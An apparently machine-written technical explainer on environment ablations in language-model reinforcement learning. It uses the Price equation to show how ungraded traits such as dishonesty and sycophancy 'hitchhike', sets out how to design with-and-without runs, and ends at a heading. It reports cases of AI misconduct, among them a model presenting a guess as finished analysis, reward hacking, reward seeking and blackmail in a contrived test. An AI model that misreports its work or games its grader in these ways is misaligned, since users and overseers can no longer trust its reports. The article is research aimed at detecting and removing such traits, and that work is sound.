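# Measuring what a single training environment teaches a language model by training with and without it

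## Training environments, behavioral traits and the question an ablation answers

An environment ablation tests what a language model learns from one kind of training task. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, and developers improve it by having it practice many kinds of tasks. In an ablation, they train the model once on all of those tasks and once without one kind, then compare how the two finished models behave. The word "ablation" comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue.

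The behavior of interest is usually one that was not scored in the training environment. Training a model to negotiate will probably make it better at negotiating, and an ordinary test can confirm that. It may also make the model slightly more likely to state falsehoods in unrelated conversations. That side effect is much harder to attribute to the negotiation training, so researchers use the ablation to test whether the training caused it.

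### How environments fit into training

Developers build language models in stages, and NVIDIA describes a typical order in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its report on an open model of that name. The model was first pretrained to predict the next token in about 20 trillion tokens of data. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated worked examples. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks itself and training made behavior that scored well more likely. NVIDIA then trained the model against more than ten specialist teacher models, so reinforcement learning need not be the last stage.

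In one round of reinforcement learning, the model receives a task and attempts it using the actions available, such as running code, searching documents or clicking buttons. Each attempt is called an episode. A grader, which may be an ordinary program or another language model with a marking scheme, scores the episode. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices in an episode more probable if it scored better than other attempts at the same task. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, made 16 attempts at each prompt, and each attempt was judged against the rest of its group. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task, as Barber and Denain explain in an overview of the field for the research group Epoch AI.

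Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the business, warn that the word "environment" has no fixed meaning. In the broad sense, an environment is a set of tasks, with tools and a grader, on which a model trains by reinforcement learning. Some people use the word only for the simulated surroundings and count the tasks and graders separately. The broad sense suits an ablation better because developers add or remove the whole package. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Excel. A task might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

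The grader in that example scores only the spreadsheet. If the model ends its work with a note falsely claiming that it double-checked the totals, its score stays the same. Any habits the model forms in writing such notes are therefore ones that nobody chose.

Developers rarely train on one environment at a time. The set of environments, with each one's share, is called the mixture. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a small mixture of about 55% multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, 30% tool use in a simulated workplace and 15% producing output in a prescribed structure. The mixture in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) had 21 environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to thousands of training environments.

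While building Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA found that training on all 21 environments together gave stable gains, whereas training on a single environment led to severe regressions on other benchmarks. So training on an environment does affect performance outside its own tasks. This is only weak evidence about honesty, since a lower benchmark score usually means a loss of ability, and training on one environment alone is a much more drastic intervention than including it as one of 21.

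### Traits, skills and single acts

A behavioral trait is a tendency that shows across many situations, such as reporting one's failures truthfully. It differs from a skill and from a single act. An episode that Anthropic published from the training of Claude Opus 5 contains an example of each. The model faced a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it chose option B because it took B to be the typical answer to this sort of puzzle. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, though it had never done that analysis.

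The model's failure to solve the puzzle shows a lack of skill, but it also committed a single act of dishonesty by presenting a guess as an analysis. It has a dishonest trait only if it does this sort of thing regularly, and not just with puzzles about cubes.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, similarly distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. More skill raises the chance of success on an ordinary test, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for the job. Their test items therefore each have a lower and an upper limit, and a system should succeed when the strength of its tendency lies between them. Their 28 propensities include the one visible in the cube puzzle, ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of answering as if expert when one is not. Knowing how able a model is does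 not settle what it will do when it has no answer, and in earlier work part of the same team found that measuring this habit helped to predict results on benchmarks where the accompanying text could not answer half of the questions.

Distinguishing a trait from isolated acts takes more data. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured 318 features of how AI agents act and write, using 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models. They kept the 79 features that passed three checks. A feature had to come out much the same in two random halves of a model's runs on a task, so that a few odd runs could not account for it. It had to be consistent across tasks, so that models scoring high on it in one tended to score high in others. Models also had to differ on it by more than a trivial amount.

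The checks that matter before an ablation are whether a trait is stable and consistent across tasks. The ablation itself tests whether two models differ. The habit in the cube puzzle may not pass the consistency check. Anthropic found many episodes in which Claude Opus 5 gave a confident answer that its reasoning could not support, but most involved mathematics, so this could be a general trait or a habit confined to one subject.

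The choice of test can also mislead. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a measured disposition describes a model only to the extent that it reappears when the questions, framing or task change. Asking the model about itself does not help much either. Zhao and colleagues compared traits extracted from models' behavior with the same models' answers to a personality questionnaire, and the correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, where 1 is perfect agreement.

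Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, supply a definition that one can calculate with. They take a prompt x and the model's output a, and give the pair a trait score s(x, a). The trait level T is the expected value of that score over the prompts and the outputs that the model produces for them:

T = E[s(x, a)]

If the score is 1 for an output that shows the trait and 0 otherwise, T is the trait rate, the share of cases in which the model shows the trait. The trait rate depends on all values of s, and a single act determines only one of them. A test estimates the rate from a sample.

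### What would have happened without the environment

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on a mixture of 40 environments. In one of them, the model plays the seller in simulated negotiations, and the grader rewards it for closing sales without checking whether its statements about the goods are true. The developer also has an honesty test unrelated to selling, and worries that the sales environment has raised the rate of false statements on this test from 5% to 7%.

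The developer can measure the 7%, because the model trained on all 40 environments exists. The 5% belongs to a model that nobody has built yet, one with the same starting point and otherwise the same training, but with 39 environments instead of 40. The developer's question is how the trait rate would differ if that model had been the one to come out of training. In symbols, with T for the trait rate on the honesty test:

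leave-one-out effect = T(all 40 environments) − T(the 39 without sales) = 7% − 5% = 2 percentage points

This question is about the causal effect of the sales environment within this particular mixture. To answer it, the developer does an ablation run, repeating the training without the sales environment and keeping everything else as equal as possible. The developer then gives both models the same test.

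Training a model a second time is expensive, so it is natural to look for the answer in existing training records, which developers already review on a large scale. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used its tools to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes. Claude models also reviewed about 400 transcripts in full, and a human checked the noteworthy claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an earlier review, in which the company found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the intent of the task. Anthropic presents such reviews as a guide to what to look for in the model's real-world behavior, which seems the right use for them.

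In the sales example, a reader might well find episodes in which the seller invents a rival bidder. These would show that the model makes false statements while selling, but not whether it makes more of them elsewhere. The model might have learned to bluff only when haggling. Or the habit might spread, as in emergent misalignment, where training on something as narrow as writing insecure code can lead to broad bad behavior. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) starts from this phenomenon.

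Transcripts of the honesty test don't help with this either. At the invented rates, the model makes 70 false statements in 1,000 cases, where it would have made 50 without the environment. Any one of the 70 could have come from pretraining, fine-tuning or one of the other 39 environments, and the transcripts don't show which. The additional 20 can be detected only by comparing the two totals.

Harmless-looking training transcripts are not enough to show that an environment had no effect on a model. The evidence for this comes from a different kind of training, in which one model imitates text written by another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model acquired a preference for dolphins from paraphrased text that had passed strict content checks. The preference rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by about 18 when the text contradicted it.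 *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) could not identify what carried the trait it studied, but it raises the possibility that traits are transferred through the selection of examples. An auditor could then approve every example and still miss a signal in the collection as a whole. Both results are reasons for caution about reinforcement learning environments, but neither carries over directly, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts rather than a teacher's text.

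A more technical shortcut is to calculate which episodes pushed the model's weights toward the behavior. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this on a case with a known answer. A small model learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten worked examples and then through reinforcement learning that gave bonus points to some of the episodes containing the response. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the bonus episodes lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repetitions, while retraining without an equal number of randomly chosen episodes changed nothing. The calculations did much worse. Ranking training steps by the size of their update, which ignores the behavior entirely, matched or beat the best of the calculations in two of three runs. A nonsense word in a small model is very different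 from honesty in a large one, but in this case removal and retraining found the known cause and the calculations did not do so reliably.

Comparing models that already exist cannot isolate the effect of one environment. The difference between the finished model and the model before reinforcement learning reflects all 40 environments at once, and a comparison with the developer's previous release also reflects every other change made between the two releases.

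Developers train a model with and without an environment to decide whether to keep the environment, repair it or drop it. Anthropic, for example, removed training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents after Claude Opus 4.7, because it had found that this training contributed to dishonesty. Dropping an environment can waste money, since Barber and Denain report that contracts for environments and tasks often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and the model may lose whatever the environment was good at teaching. In the sales example, a repair might be a grader that deducts points for false claims about the goods. The developer would then need another run, with the repaired environment in place of the old one, to check whether the repair worked. If the first comparison shows no effect on honesty, the developer can keep the sales environment and has to look elsewhere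 for the source of the false statements.

The effect can also be welcome. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI mixed a small share of scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a larger body of ordinary training. They compared the result with a model trained without those scenarios, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computing. The model trained with the scenarios did better on most of the tests of deception, honesty and reward hacking (scoring well by a route that a grader's designers did not intend). A finding like that gives a developer a reason to keep an environment even if it teaches no needed skill.

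## How an environment changes a trait that its grader does not score

Training with the invented sales environment could make the model less truthful, even though the grader never checks whether the seller's claims are true. The grader scores each episode as a whole, so a good score makes everything the model wrote in that episode more probable, including sentences that did not affect the score. If the model misleads buyers more often in episodes that end in a sale than in episodes that don't, misleading becomes more common as training goes on.

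Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to animal breeding. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. A trait can hitchhike because it helps to earn the reward. Lying does this when a seller invents a rival bidder to hurry a buyer into signing. A trait can also hitchhike because it tends to occur alongside something that helps, as floppy ears did with tameness. For example, a confident style might close more sales, and confident messages might also contain more false claims.

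### The Price equation

To calculate how far a trait moves, Soubki and colleagues derive an equation that George Price published in 1970 for tracking a trait's average across the generations of an evolving population. They start from the trait level T = E[s(x, a)], the average trait score over prompts x and outputs a. An update to the model changes the probability of each prompt-output pair. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is the pair's multiplier, ω:

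ω(x, a) = new probability of (x, a) / old probability of (x, a)

An output whose probability goes from 2% to 3% has a multiplier of 1.5. Averaged over the old model's outputs, the multiplier is exactly 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update. (This assumes that the update gives no probability to outputs that had none before.)

Let E stand for the average over the old model's outputs, and let Δs be any change in the score of one and the same output between the old model and the new one. Multiplying by ω turns old probabilities into new ones, so the new trait level is E[ω(s + Δs)]. Subtracting the old level gives the change:

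ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

Since E[ω] = 1, one can write E[s] as E[ω]E[s]. The difference E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance, or selection term, is the part of the change that comes from some outputs becoming more probable and others less. E[ωΔs], or the transmission term, is the part that comes from a change in the scores themselves.

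The transmission term is zero for a trait that can be scored from the written output alone, as long as the scoring rule stays fixed. A false statement about a car's mileage is false whichever version of the model wrote it. But if a developer switched to a stricter judge between two honesty tests, identical answers would get different scores, and the transmission term would include the difference. The term can also be non-zero when the trait is something inside the model, such as the strength of an internal signal, because training may change how the model represents the same text.

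Suppose that 20% of a model's responses mislead and that one update multiplies their probability by 1.10. Their share rises to 22%, so the share of other responses falls from 80% to 78%.

| Response | Share before | Multiplier ω | Trait score s | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 20% | 1.10 | 1 | 22% |
| Not misleading | 80% | 0.975 | 0 | 78% |

Here E[ωs] is 0.20 × 1.10 = 0.22, and E[ω]E[s] is 1 × 0.20 = 0.20. The covariance is therefore 0.02, and the trait rate rises by two percentage points to 22%.

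A fairly small difference in success could produce that multiplier. Imagine an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each response by its chance of closing the sale, divided by the average chance. If 20% of responses are misleading and they close the sale 55% of the time, while the others close it 48.75% of the time, the average is 50% and the multipliers are 1.10 and 0.975. If those success rates stayed the same, ten such updates would raise the trait rate from 20% to about 46%. Real updates are messier, and their size depends on the settings of the training program, but small advantages can accumulate similarly.

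When training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task, a trait's correlation with success across the whole environment is a poor guide to whether training will favor it. For example, the model might mislead mostly when the simulated buyer is already eager to sign. Misleading would then correlate with success across all episodes, but honest attempts with the same buyers would do just as well, so training would not favor the misleading ones.

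### Traits that the model never shows

If no response misleads, s is zero everywhere, so the covariance is also zero and reweighting has nothing to amplify. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of reward, and some actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common where it went with high quality and less common where it went with low quality, while a trait that no action had could not change.

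*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that a reward can act only on what the model tries. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* gives some evidence that reinforcement learning largely changes how often a model does things it already does. It found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed fairly stable during training, while training changed how often the model used each one.

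It is hard to show that a real language model never produces a trait, because almost any text has some probability and a trait that does not turn up in a test may just be rare. A response with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly be missing from a test of 1,000 cases, yet 97 updates with a multiplier of 1.10 would bring it to about 1%. Most training runs would hardly ever sample such a response directly, so its probability would have to rise along with that of similar, more common responses. A measured trait rate of zero before training therefore makes a large increase less likely, but does not rule it out.

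### Hints that are sometimes right

Soubki and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user suggests. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B." The grader gave a point for the correct option, whether or not the model had agreed with the hint.

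They made six versions of this environment. In five of them the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the sixth had no hints. They trained three models on each version, one per seed, for a total of 18 runs. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight attempts at each question. For a given seed, all six versions had the same questions in the same order, so those runs differed in little besides the hints.

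To measure sycophancy, the researchers tested models on 512 questions, showing each question with two different wrong hints. They measured how often a model chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it, and subtracted how often it chose that same option when the hint pointed elsewhere. Without the subtraction, the measure would overstate sycophancy, because a model that is bad at arithmetic will sometimes pick the hinted option by accident. The result is 0 for a model that hints do not affect and 1 for a model that always copies them.

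Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. In the other three versions (hints right 10% of the time, hints right 25% of the time, and no hints), the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. This is probably because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint beats guessing only if the hint is right more often than that. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left little room for working out the answer.

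The grader was correct and identical in all six versions, so a developer who checked only the grader would have had no warning that three of the environments produce models that copy wrong answers. But I think this case is closer to the invented bidder than to the floppy ears, because copying the hint was a way to earn points.

The Price equation closely matched the measured changes, differing from them by less than 0.033 on average in every version at the end of training. This agreement is limited evidence for hitchhiking because, when the scores are fixed, E[ωs] is by definition the new trait level, so the equation can miss only through sampling error. The evidence comes mainly from the difference between the six versions. That evidence covers only a small change from training to test, since the test had the same kind of arithmetic questions with differently worded hints. It doesn't show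 whether these models also became more agreeable about politics or medicine.

### Features inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that are each active on some kinds of text. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which has about two billion parameters, on grade-school math problems for 20 updates and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked 15 of the 32,768 features at one layer. Before training, five of these were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature activity and the transmission term was zero.

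Features that went with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that went with wrong answers became weaker. The five unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall. Across three runs, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Most features stopped changing after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept growing, from about 16% early in training to 63% at the end, so a rising reward curve is a poor guide to whether a trait is still changing.

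When the researchers repeated the experiment with all layers trainable, the transmission term averaged 55% of the size of the measured change for features associated with correct answers, but only 2% for those associated with wrong answers. For one feature, the selection and transmission terms had opposite signs in all three runs. Selection raised its level by about 0.10, because texts that activated it became more common, and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the same texts now activated it less. Someone who saw only the overall fall would have missed the selection in its favor, a problem that tests of written behavior avoid.

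Many of the traits that change without being scored are probably harmless. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also followed internal features during training, and found that those that grew with reward mostly concerned formatting and the layout of reasoning steps. One feature, whose activity correlated with reward at 0.93, was active on paragraph breaks. Much of the improvement in short training runs came from giving answers in a form the grader could read, and accuracy rose only modestly under lenient marking.

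Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a method of accounting. It cannot forecast where a training run will go, because calculating the multipliers requires the updated model. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait, but they did not test this. The sales environment might need this kind of repair.

### What moves the multipliers

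The equation takes the multipliers as given. It does not show which parts of training produced them, and a developer needs to know this when deciding whether to drop an environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to fill this gap. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can act on those pressures. Both approaches break a change in a trait into parts. Soubki and colleagues separate changes in what the model writes from changes in how a given output scores, whereas Apollo Research looks for the reasons some outputs become more likely.

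An ablation measures how training on one set of prompts changes answers to another. In the toy table, each prompt had its own numbers, so an update for one prompt did not change the others. Training such a model on sales would never affect its results on a separate honesty test. In a language model, all prompts use the same weights, so changing the weights to improve performance on sales can also change answers about history.

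Some simple calculus makes the dependence clearer. Let h be the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the trait rate on the honesty test fastest. Let g₁ to g₄₀ be the directions in which the 40 environments push the weights, w₁ to w₄₀ their shares of the mixture, and η the size of the step. Leaving aside the ways in which training programs rescale their updates, one small step changes the trait rate by about

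ΔT ≈ η (w₁ g₁·h + w₂ g₂·h + … + w₄₀ g₄₀·h)

The product g·h is positive if training in an environment moves the weights partly in the direction that raises the trait, and negative if it moves them partly in the opposite direction. For the sales environment, g·h may be close to zero even while the model learns to mislead buyers, because the weights that change may hardly affect its answers on the honesty test. The covariance between misleading buyers and succeeding in the sales tasks is therefore not enough to predict the test result.

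Removing the sales environment deletes its term from every step. It also changes the model's weights at later steps, and because every g and h depends on the current weights, the contributions of the other 39 environments change too. The leave-one-out effect includes both changes. It is specific to this mixture, and the sales environment could have a different effect in another.

People are not yet good at predicting which traits will move together. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a contest in which outsiders predicted the results of an experiment with 24 behavioral tendencies. The experimenters fine-tuned models toward and away from each tendency and measured the effect on the others. The best outsider scored 0.36, where 0 meant no useful information and 0.85 was the highest possible score. Counting the predictions left blank as zeros lowered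 that to 0.28. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may differ, but the low scores are a reason to run the comparison instead of trusting a theory about what will spread.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini model had picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They found small sets of prompts where using answers from a different teacher model removed these two habits, but deleting the prompts did not. If several environments can likewise teach the same habit, removing one of them may change little, even though it would have taught the habit by itself.

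### The starting model

The covariance also depends on what the model does before training. With the success rates from the sales example, one idealized update would raise a trait's frequency from 50% to 53%, but from 1% to only about 1.1%. So an environment could look harmless with one starting model and harmful with another that already misleads more often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such rich-get-richer dynamics, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect which of them training amplifies. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training can offset a lower initial probability of reasoning about reward.

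Results from real models differ too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions more often did what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but a developer cannot assume that an effect measured in one model, however carefully, will appear in the next.

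## Setting up the runs with and without the environment

In the sales example, "without the environment" could mean training on the other 39 environments, training on a handful of them or not training at all. The developer also has to decide what to do with the training time that the sales tasks would have taken. These choices affect what the difference between the models measures.

### Four contrasts

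Let M be the full mixture of 40 environments, e the sales environment, and e′ a repaired version of e whose grader deducts points for false claims. Let B be a small base mixture of perhaps five environments. T(X) is the trait rate on the honesty test after training on X.

| Contrast | Definition | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | T(M) − T(M without e) | Whether to drop an environment already in use |
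| Add-one effect | T(B with e) − T(B) | Whether to buy or build a new environment |
| Solo effect | T(e alone) − T(no training) | Whether the environment deserves a closer look |
| Repair effect | T(M) − T(M with e′ in place of e) | Whether a fix has worked |

In the example, the leave-one-out effect is 2 percentage points. If a model trained with the repaired environment makes false statements in 5.5% of cases, the repair effect is 1.5 points. The developer needs both contrasts to see that the repaired environment still leaves the rate half a point higher than dropping it would.

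A repair contrast should keep the tasks the same and change the grader. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran this kind of control in their study of beneficial traits, keeping the conversations but replacing the reward for beneficial behavior with one for general helpfulness. The resulting model did not significantly beat the baseline on any of ten tests, so the original gains could not have come from the conversations alone.

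An add-one test takes less compute because the base mixture is small. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one for text that the model learns to predict, not for reinforcement learning. To judge a new dataset, the developers trained one model on five billion tokens of it plus five billion of web text, and compared it with a model trained on ten billion tokens of web text. They then put promising datasets into full-size mixtures of 100 billion tokens to see how the sources worked together. A buyer of environments needs that second stage too, because the final model will be trained on the full mixture.

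The solo effect is the hardest to interpret because it combines the effects specific to selling with those that any reinforcement learning would have on the model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their experiments, which compared their trained model with a model from before reinforcement learning. A large solo effect is a reason to run one of the other contrasts.

The contrasts can also disagree. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports this for one part of a training recipe, a more precise calculation in the model's last layer. Adding it to a baseline raised the estimated final success rate on math problems from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference in a model of the same size, apparently because another part of the recipe was less sensitive to the numerical errors that the more precise calculation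 corrected. An environment could likewise have a large add-one effect on honesty and a leave-one-out effect near zero.

### Filling the gap

Suppose that the full run has 4,000 updates and every environment gets an equal share. The sales environment then accounts for 2.5% of the training, or 100 updates' worth. The developer can fill that gap in three ways:

- Train for only 3,900 updates.
- Keep 4,000 updates and give the other 39 environments slightly more each.
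- Keep 4,000 updates and put a filler environment in the empty place.

As a rough approximation, treat the contributions of the environments as amounts that add up. Let c be the number of percentage points that 100 updates' worth of sales training adds to the trait rate, a the average for the other 39 environments, and f the figure for the filler. The measured effects are then:

shorter training: c

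more of everything else: c − a

filler: c − f

If c is 1.8, a is −0.2 and f is 0.5, the three versions give different but correct effects for the sales environment: 1.8 points compared with no training, 2.0 compared with average training and 1.3 compared with the filler.

If the run without the environment is shorter, any difference between the two models might come from the extra training itself, whatever it contained. This problem arises in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The researchers trained one model on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave well, and another on a similar amount in which AIs behave badly. A third model skipped this stage. On tests in ordinary chat, both of the first two models scored at least as well as the third. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment made the subject more salient, whether the AIs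 behaved well or badly. A fourth model, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would have helped to separate that explanation from the effect of longer training.

Giving the other environments more keeps the amount of training equal but changes their doses. With 40 environments the change is small, since each of the rest gets 2.6% more than before. It is much larger in a small mixture. *LatentGym* (2026) describes runs on four simple games, leaving out one game at a time. With equal shares, each of the remaining games goes from a quarter of the training to a third. (Those runs had a different purpose, which was to see whether practice on three games helped with the fourth.)

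A filler leaves the other environments unchanged, but the developer has to find one that does not itself affect honesty. Even arithmetic might teach a model to sound certain. *Olmo 3* used web text as its filler, a sensible choice because the model had already seen a great deal of it. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) copied one trained model into three branches, which received new data, the same number of duplicates of old data, and nothing extra. Comparing the first two branches shows the effect of content, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the amount of data. More tasks from environments already in the mixture could serve as the duplicates.

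If the developer is deciding whether to drop the sales environment, giving its training time to the other environments is usually the right choice, because the developer would probably do the same after dropping it. A filler environment is better for finding out what about the sales tasks affects honesty.

### Equal compute, reward or capability

Two runs are compute-matched if they use the same amount of training compute. For example, the baseline of Jagadeesh and colleagues used ordinary tasks for the 5% of training that the other model devoted to beneficial traits. Compute-matched runs can still differ in their number of updates. If a negotiation takes 20,000 tokens and a filler task takes 2,000, equal compute allows roughly ten times as many filler episodes, and matching the number of episodes instead would give the filler run less compute. Choosing a filler task with episodes of similar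 length makes the two kinds of matching nearly agree.

A developer could instead stop both runs when they reach the same reward on the 39 shared environments, in order to compare models that have learned equally much. But if practice in selling also speeds up learning elsewhere, the run with the sales environment will stop sooner, and the two runs will also differ in how much they trained on the shared environments. Models that earn equal reward can also have different dispositions. Geodesic built a toy model with two motives that earn the same reward in training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Three runs that started with different proportions of the motives had indistinguishable success rates in training, but only one of them behaved well outside it.

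One reason to match the models for capability is that a difference in skill can change a test result even when the models have the same disposition. Suppose an honesty test asks models to finish a task and then report whether they succeeded, and two models each falsely report success on 20% of the tasks they fail. If one fails half of the tasks and the other fails a quarter, they make false reports on 10% and 5% of all tasks. The more skilled model looks twice as honest, although both are equally likely to lie when they fail.

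One could look for checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training) at which the two models are equally capable, but this has the same drawback as stopping at equal reward. It is usually better to keep compute equal, measure capability separately and report the share of failures that each model lies about. Tasks that neither model can do are especially useful. OpenAI checked its three models on science questions and programming problems and found no significant differences in general ability. Refusals need a similar check, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false statements. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model refused more often than the baseline on alignment tests (23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2%), so they repeated the comparison on cases that neither model had refused.

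### Where the runs separate

The most direct ablation trains both models from the point where reinforcement learning begins. To save compute, a team can train one model most of the way, copy it, and remove the environment from one copy's training. It can also briefly continue training a nearly finished model. The math data tests in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) worked this way, and 19 of them together used fewer tokens than three full runs of that training stage.

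*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a careful procedure for such a branch, called Branch-and-Hold:

1. Train one model to the branch point and save its complete state.
2. Make two copies and change one thing in one of them.
3. For a set number of steps, give both copies the same recorded data in the same order, with the same random choices.
4. Measure the difference, then let both runs continue normally to the end and measure it again.
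5. Repeat everything with other seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

The complete state includes the weights and the running averages of past updates kept by the optimizer, the part of the training program that calculates each update. If each step multiplies the influence of an old update by β, half of that influence is gone after log 0.5 / log β steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 for β = 0.999. The optimizer's averages can therefore still reflect earlier sales training hundreds of steps into a branch without the sales environment. The developer can keep these averages or clear them, but has to do the same in both branches.

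In reinforcement learning, the two runs cannot use identical data for long, because each model trains on its own attempts at the tasks, and these differ once the weights differ. The team can still give both models the shared tasks in the same order and use the same graders, number of attempts per task and learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates over the run. Using the same random seed removes only part of the chance variation, because some computing operations give slightly different results when repeated.

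A late branch can miss an effect because both copies have already trained on the environment. If the developer removes the sales tasks after 3,000 of the 4,000 updates, the comparison measures only what the last quarter of sales training added, and the habit may have formed long before. A branch at update ten of the math experiment by Soubki and colleagues would have shown little effect on most of the internal features, because they had already settled. The model may also be changing more slowly by the time of a late branch. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the weights change less between neighboring checkpoints late in training, though its evidence comes from pretraining a small model.

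Branching late with an environment that the model has never seen avoids the first problem, but the result still depends on the checkpoint. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers prepared models with a mixture of behaviors, each tied to the kind of question asked. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions then reduced performance on another set to zero, even in a version where the sets differed only in a label in front of each question. The researchers built these models to show that this could happen, so we can't tell from the result how common it is.

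A short continuation can also exaggerate an environment's effect. In the *Olmo 3* tests, the new dataset made up half of the training, while an environment in the sales example makes up a fortieth. Later training can weaken an effect that first looked large. OpenAI's models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the stories they were trained on. On most tests further from those stories, the model trained on good behavior did no better than the one trained on bad behavior, and the effects of the bad stories tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

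Rankings from short runs can reverse in longer ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, small batches of prompts sometimes looked better early on, but larger batches overtook them as compute grew. These results concern success on math problems, and rankings on traits may be no more stable.

OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after reinforcement learning, because it could have strengthened or masked the differences the experiment was meant to measure. A developer deciding what to release needs to know which differences remain after safety training, so it is best to give both models the same safety training and test them before and after it.

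### Dose

The developer can train with several different shares of the sales environment, for example 0%, 1.25%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, instead of only with and without it. If false statements become steadily more common as the share rises, chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single difference between two runs. A larger share can also reveal an effect that is too small to detect at 2.5%. If false statements become more common only from 5%, the developer can keep the environment at its current share.

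An environment's effect may not be proportional to its share of the training mixture. In the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, sycophancy jumped between the versions with 25% and 50% correct hints. They varied the environment's content, not its share of a mixture, but thresholds could also occur when the share varies. So a large effect at a share of 10% can't simply be divided by four to get the effect at 2.5%.

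The planned share may also differ from the effective dose. Tasks on which every attempt gets the same score teach the model nothing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* recommends leaving them out of the calculation and permanently retiring any task that the model solves at least 90% of the time. If the model soon learns to close nearly every sale, the sales environment may still use 2.5% of the episodes but teach almost nothing. A team should therefore record how many groups of attempts had unequal scores. Raising one environment's share also lowers the shares of others, so a dose experiment needs the same decision about filling the gap.

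### Why two releases are not an ablation pair

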